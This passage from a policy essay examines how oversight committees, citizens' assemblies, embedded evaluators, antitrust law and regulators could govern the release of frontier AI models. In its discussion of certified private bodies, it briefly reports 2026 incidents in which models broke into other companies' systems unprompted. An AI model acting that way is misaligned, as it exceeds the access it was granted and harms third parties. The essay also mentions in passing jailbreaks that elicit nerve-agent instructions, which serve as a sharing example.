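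The panel would have to be free to choose its own topics. Meta's two guiding questions for the forum on agents are how people should use them and where users see the most value. Neither covers whether companies should slow down. Yet *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans in a recent poll favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. A panel with an open agenda might well have raised the subject. But its members could overlook dangers that only specialists know about, so the committee should be able to add topics too.

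### A panel that advises on acceptable risk

Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying recently that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. How many bad things to accept, and how bad they can be, is partly a question of values, and a lab's chief executive has no special authority on such questions.

A citizens' panel could decide how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one, and its answer could determine the committee's voting rule. For the committee of five described earlier, a simple majority is best if releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad, and unanimity is best if it is 200 times as bad. Experts can estimate how often members make mistakes, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say which ratio is right. The panel could set separate ratios for different dangers, such as fraud and pandemics.

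The mock jury results are a reason not to ask a group to agree on a number. It would be safer to have members choose confidentially between a few concrete options, both before and after the discussion, and to publish both sets of results. If the discussion moved nearly everyone in one direction, a second panel could repeat the exercise with different moderators.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose that a global citizens' assembly consider how fast frontier AI should advance. They argue that a lab can't reassure a rival that it is holding back when the evaluators work for the lab and apply limits the lab has chosen. An independent assembly would make the limits more credible, but someone would still have to inspect the labs.

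### Deliberation inside an expert committee

An expert committee can use the procedures of a citizens' assembly without choosing its members by lottery. Before discussing a model, it could ask one expert to write the case for release and another the case against, and have a non-voting moderator make sure members consider both. This would help most on a committee whose members mostly agree, since like-minded groups are the ones that tend to become more extreme through discussion.

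Confidential votes are harder for an AI oversight committee to copy. They would protect a lab employee who privately disagrees with her employer, but they would also hide the kind of bias that researchers looked for in the FDA advisers' recorded votes. The committee could collect confidential assessments first and then hold a public vote in which members give reasons.

Deliberation will probably bring smaller benefits on an AI oversight committee than it did in Dallas, where participants had party loyalties but their jobs didn't depend on their answers. A lab's representative may be persuaded by the evidence and still have instructions to vote the other way. Deliberative procedures are therefore likely to help most among the independent members.

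### Technical difficulty, secrecy and speed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that theorists of deliberation, like technocrats, idealise citizens' capacity for reasoning. Ireland's assembly handled difficult questions of law and medicine, but its members could rely on settled knowledge for much of that work. By contrast, experts still disagree about how to test a frontier model.

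One answer is to give citizens a narrower task. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that 100 citizens study AI for three months, then select three constitutions for AI models from a pool drafted by labs and others. The citizens wouldn't have to do the technical drafting, but whoever fills the pool and writes the citizens' training material would have considerable power, so the labs shouldn't control either. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would keep citizens out of technical diagnosis altogether. An assembly would state values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, and later review whether institutions had respected them.

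The same division deals with most of the secrecy problem. A panel of 100 citizens, like the EU's Advisory Forum, would be too big to trust with a lab's secrets, but citizens don't need trade secrets to say how much risk is acceptable. They would need some confidential facts to judge whether a committee had acted properly. Independent members could prepare an account of those facts that left out dangerous details, once the decision was no longer urgent.

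The most serious objection to letting citizens decide on releases is that assemblies are slow. Ireland's assembly took about five months to reach its recommendations on abortion, and the referendum came 13 months later. Hassabis's proposal allows up to 30 days to review a model. Xiyue proposes that citizens set the limits of emergency action beforehand, so that officials can act quickly within them. These limits could soon be out of date, so a panel would have to revisit them perhaps once a year, and sooner if models gained an unexpected ability.

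Landemore suggests starting with a global consultation that uses AI models to question people and summarise their answers within months. Slower human assemblies would correct the result later. She acknowledges that the models aren't neutral and that a few labs control them. That may be tolerable for a general statement of what people want from AI, but a committee that oversees labs shouldn't depend on those labs' models to learn what the public thinks of the labs.

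## What can make competing labs keep to a committee's decisions?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators permanently inside labs, coordinating the pace of development between labs, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". President Trump and most of the largest American technology companies also supported the idea of outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

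Each step needs stronger enforcement than the one before. A lab can admit evaluators on its own, but it may agree to slow down only if its rivals do too, and no single government can compel every lab in the world.

### What became of the evaluator pledge?

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. These terms look better than what Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought earlier, which was significant control over what reviewers could publish.

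Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

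The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a number of evaluators argue that nobody should assess a lab from the inside while doing other major business with it.

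OpenAI moved more slowly and was still finalising contracts in October. The agreement with four evaluators described earlier appears to be the result. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, that matters whatever the reason for the dismissals, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

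No law requires either lab to keep its evaluators. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could tell the public but apparently couldn't make Anthropic restore it.

### Why can't the labs simply agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering the companies' justifications.

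Suppose OpenAI tells Anthropic about a trick that gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent. Both can fix the flaw and keep competing. If they agree that neither will release a stronger model before June, their customers lose what competition would have brought them by then. Such a deal looks like an agreement to restrict output, even if both labs sincerely fear a disaster.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason to doubt that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

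In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other labs should also stop work on similar models. Felstead assesses the legal risk of four versions of their scheme.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
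| Pausing agreement | Labs contract with each other to pause | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab contracts with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

An oversight committee would most resemble the mutual auditor model. The antitrust risk comes from the labs' agreement that one lab's failed test stops another lab's work. Independent auditing and objective tests would help the labs argue that courts should judge this agreement under the rule of reason.

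A committee could reduce the antitrust risk by asking each lab to promise only that it will pause its own model if that model fails. Such promises might be enough if each lab prefers to pause when the others do (a stag hunt), but not if each lab gains by continuing whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma). If the labs negotiated their promises together, a court might still find that they had an agreement.

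Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that consumers sued four AI companies in September over an alleged slowdown pact. The consumers acknowledge that AI may be dangerous but argue that the companies are not allowed to respond by restricting competition. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's essay may not amount to one.

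### What have the enforcers said?

AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson has a point, because a lab that pauses under a legal requirement needs no exemption. But Congress hasn't passed such a requirement, and a lab might honestly want protection until it does.

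Other current and former officials think existing law allows labs to collaborate enough on safety, according to Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official overseeing antitrust, invited any lab with a concrete concern to come and discuss it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, said that labs don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

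Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity in which the two agencies assured companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, costs or output. A similar statement for AI could protect labs that exchange jailbreaks and incident reports, but it wouldn't settle whether they may discuss release dates.

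In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance, but neither agency appears to have issued any on cooperation between labs by early December. The AI guidance that the department published on 3 December covers how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance programmes (Eslinger (2026), in *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*). It emphasises limits on what automated systems may do, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The department's new AI task force includes the Antitrust Division (MeriTalk, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*), but its published duties, listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, don't mention cooperation between competitors.

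Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

### Which legal routes are open?

Felstead surveyed the options in November 2025, before the present dispute.

| Route | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantee joint research the rule of reason, and let labs that notify the government avoid triple damages | Excludes output restrictions, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses |
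| Copy the 2015 cybersecurity exemption | Let labs share information and help each other with frontier risks | Needs a new law, and may not cover pauses |
| Issue new guidelines with a safe harbour | Tell labs in advance what the agencies will accept | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and a new administration can change course |
| Request a business review letter | Tell labs whether the Justice Department intends to sue over a specific plan | States only a present intention, and the department may decline to answer |
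| Use section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Give companies a defence if the president approves their voluntary agreement | Felstead leaves it for future study |

The agencies had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members held no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A collaboration that included all the leading labs would probably fail both tests.

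Triple damages matter because private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. In the earlier stag hunt, an expected legal cost of 1.5 for each lab turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If that cost consisted entirely of triple damages, limiting plaintiffs to actual damages would cut it to 0.5. Mutual care would then be worth 3.5 to each lab, again more than the 3 that a lab gets by racing alone.

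The research act also protects standards organisations while they develop standards, which is useful for the planned Standards Authority. To qualify, an organisation's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Giving outsiders seats could therefore help the Authority qualify, as well as improve its decisions. But the protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, and writing a standard for tests is very different from telling labs when to release models.

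These routes make cooperation safer for labs that already want it, but none of them makes an unwilling lab cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, which would make competition law a weaker excuse for doing nothing.

### Four sources of force

| Source | If a lab refuses | If a lab leaves |
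|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The committee publishes the refusal | The committee publishes the departure |
| Contract | The lab owes damages, or loses a deposit, insurance or a service | It is free once the contract ends |
| Delegation from a regulator | The committee imposes a penalty, and the regulator backs it | It loses its right to operate, or a legal privilege |
| Statute | A court or agency fines the lab or stops its conduct | It must give up the market or move |

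**Publicity** needs no new law, so a committee can use it immediately. It works best on a lab that markets itself as safe or whose staff would be troubled by public criticism. A lab with loyal customers and a chief executive who doesn't mind criticism can wait until the coverage ends. The committee also needs something to publish, so METR's right to report without Anthropic's approval matters more than its office space.

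A **contract** can require a lab to post a deposit that it loses if it violates a committee decision. But if a lab could earn $500 million by cheating and had an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. American courts also tend not to enforce a contractual penalty far above the other side's likely loss, and a committee loses little money when a lab releases a model early.

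Third parties such as insurers and investors can also impose conditions on labs. The nuclear utilities' insurer requires them to belong to the industry's inspection body, and insurers of AI labs could similarly require a committee's approval. This would have little effect on a lab rich enough to go without insurance. Investors can attach conditions when a lab needs money, but they may also be eager for the next release.

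Cloud providers have more leverage, because a lab without computing power can't train or sell models. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI. If they jointly refused to serve a rival that had defied their committee, the rival could sue them for an illegal boycott. To avoid this, each provider would have to set its own terms. A lab that owns its data centres could ignore those terms.

**Delegation** lets a private committee use a regulator's power. If membership is compulsory, as it is for nearly all brokers who deal with the American public, a lab that leaves has to stop doing business, whereas a lab that leaves a voluntary committee loses only the benefits of membership. Delegation also depends on the regulator being willing to act and on courts allowing a private body to punish companies under public supervision.

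Only a **statute** can both compel labs and remove the antitrust problem for whatever it requires, but its force depends on the penalty. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If delay costs a lab $10 million a day, avoiding two and a half hours of delay saves it more than the maximum fine for one violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

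### Giving certified private bodies a legal role

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own approach. A lab could opt in by choosing one and submitting to its standards. If the body certified that the lab had taken heightened care, the lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

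Ball proposes that these bodies oversee each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, because individual models change too quickly to oversee one by one. He says the bodies could also pass safety information between labs that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

The size of the reward also limits what a body can demand. If protection saves a lab $200 million a year in expected legal costs, the lab would accept certification that costs $50 million a year, but would leave if the body demanded a delay that cost $1 billion. Leaving would cost even less if the lab kept its protection for models it had already released.

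Competition between the bodies could also let labs choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a government willing to discipline a body that the largest companies like. Protection from lawsuits could make labs less careful about misuse, and it wouldn't apply to incidents like those of 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems without a customer asking them to.

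California's SB 813, as originally written in 2025, followed a similar plan. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite such bills, so these descriptions may not match current law.

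Anthropic backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all transparency measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A transparency law can give a committee evidence, but it doesn't oblige a lab to follow the committee's decisions.

### The case for a public agency

In another essay in June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder reports that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay.

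An agency doesn't need the labs' consent, labs can't resign from it, and its staff don't depend on fees that labs could withdraw. One U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert went further than Amodei and argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. The expert favored regulation before harm occurs instead of an exemption that lets the same companies decide together.

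Ball replies that a central regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough. His objection is strongest against an agency that writes and runs all the tests itself. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem because outside specialists would do the testing and officials would decide only how to respond to the results. Officials would still have to understand those results, and an agency can also be lenient or give in to the president. These weaknesses are a reason for the committee to publish its own findings, but it still needs someone to enforce them.

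### Labs in other countries

A US statute can apply to a foreign lab that sells in the United States, but it is hard to enforce against one that gives its model weights away online. Conditions on the supply of chips and cloud services give somewhat more leverage over such a lab, but only until it finds another supplier.

Even if Congress exempted a joint pause from US antitrust law, the European Commission could still investigate the pause's effects on European customers. Felstead suggests looking at the exemptions that the EU and Australia already allow for some kinds of cooperation. A committee with members from several countries would have to check its rules against each country's competition law.

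The hardest case is a foreign lab that refuses to join and is close behind. Suppose American labs lead it by eight months. If the foreign lab kept its pace, a three-month pause would leave them five months ahead, while a year's pause would put them behind. The American labs could accept a pause more easily if they agreed to end it early should the foreign lab come within, say, two months. But they would need to know how advanced its unreleased models were, and each American lab would have a reason to exaggerate the foreign lab's progress.
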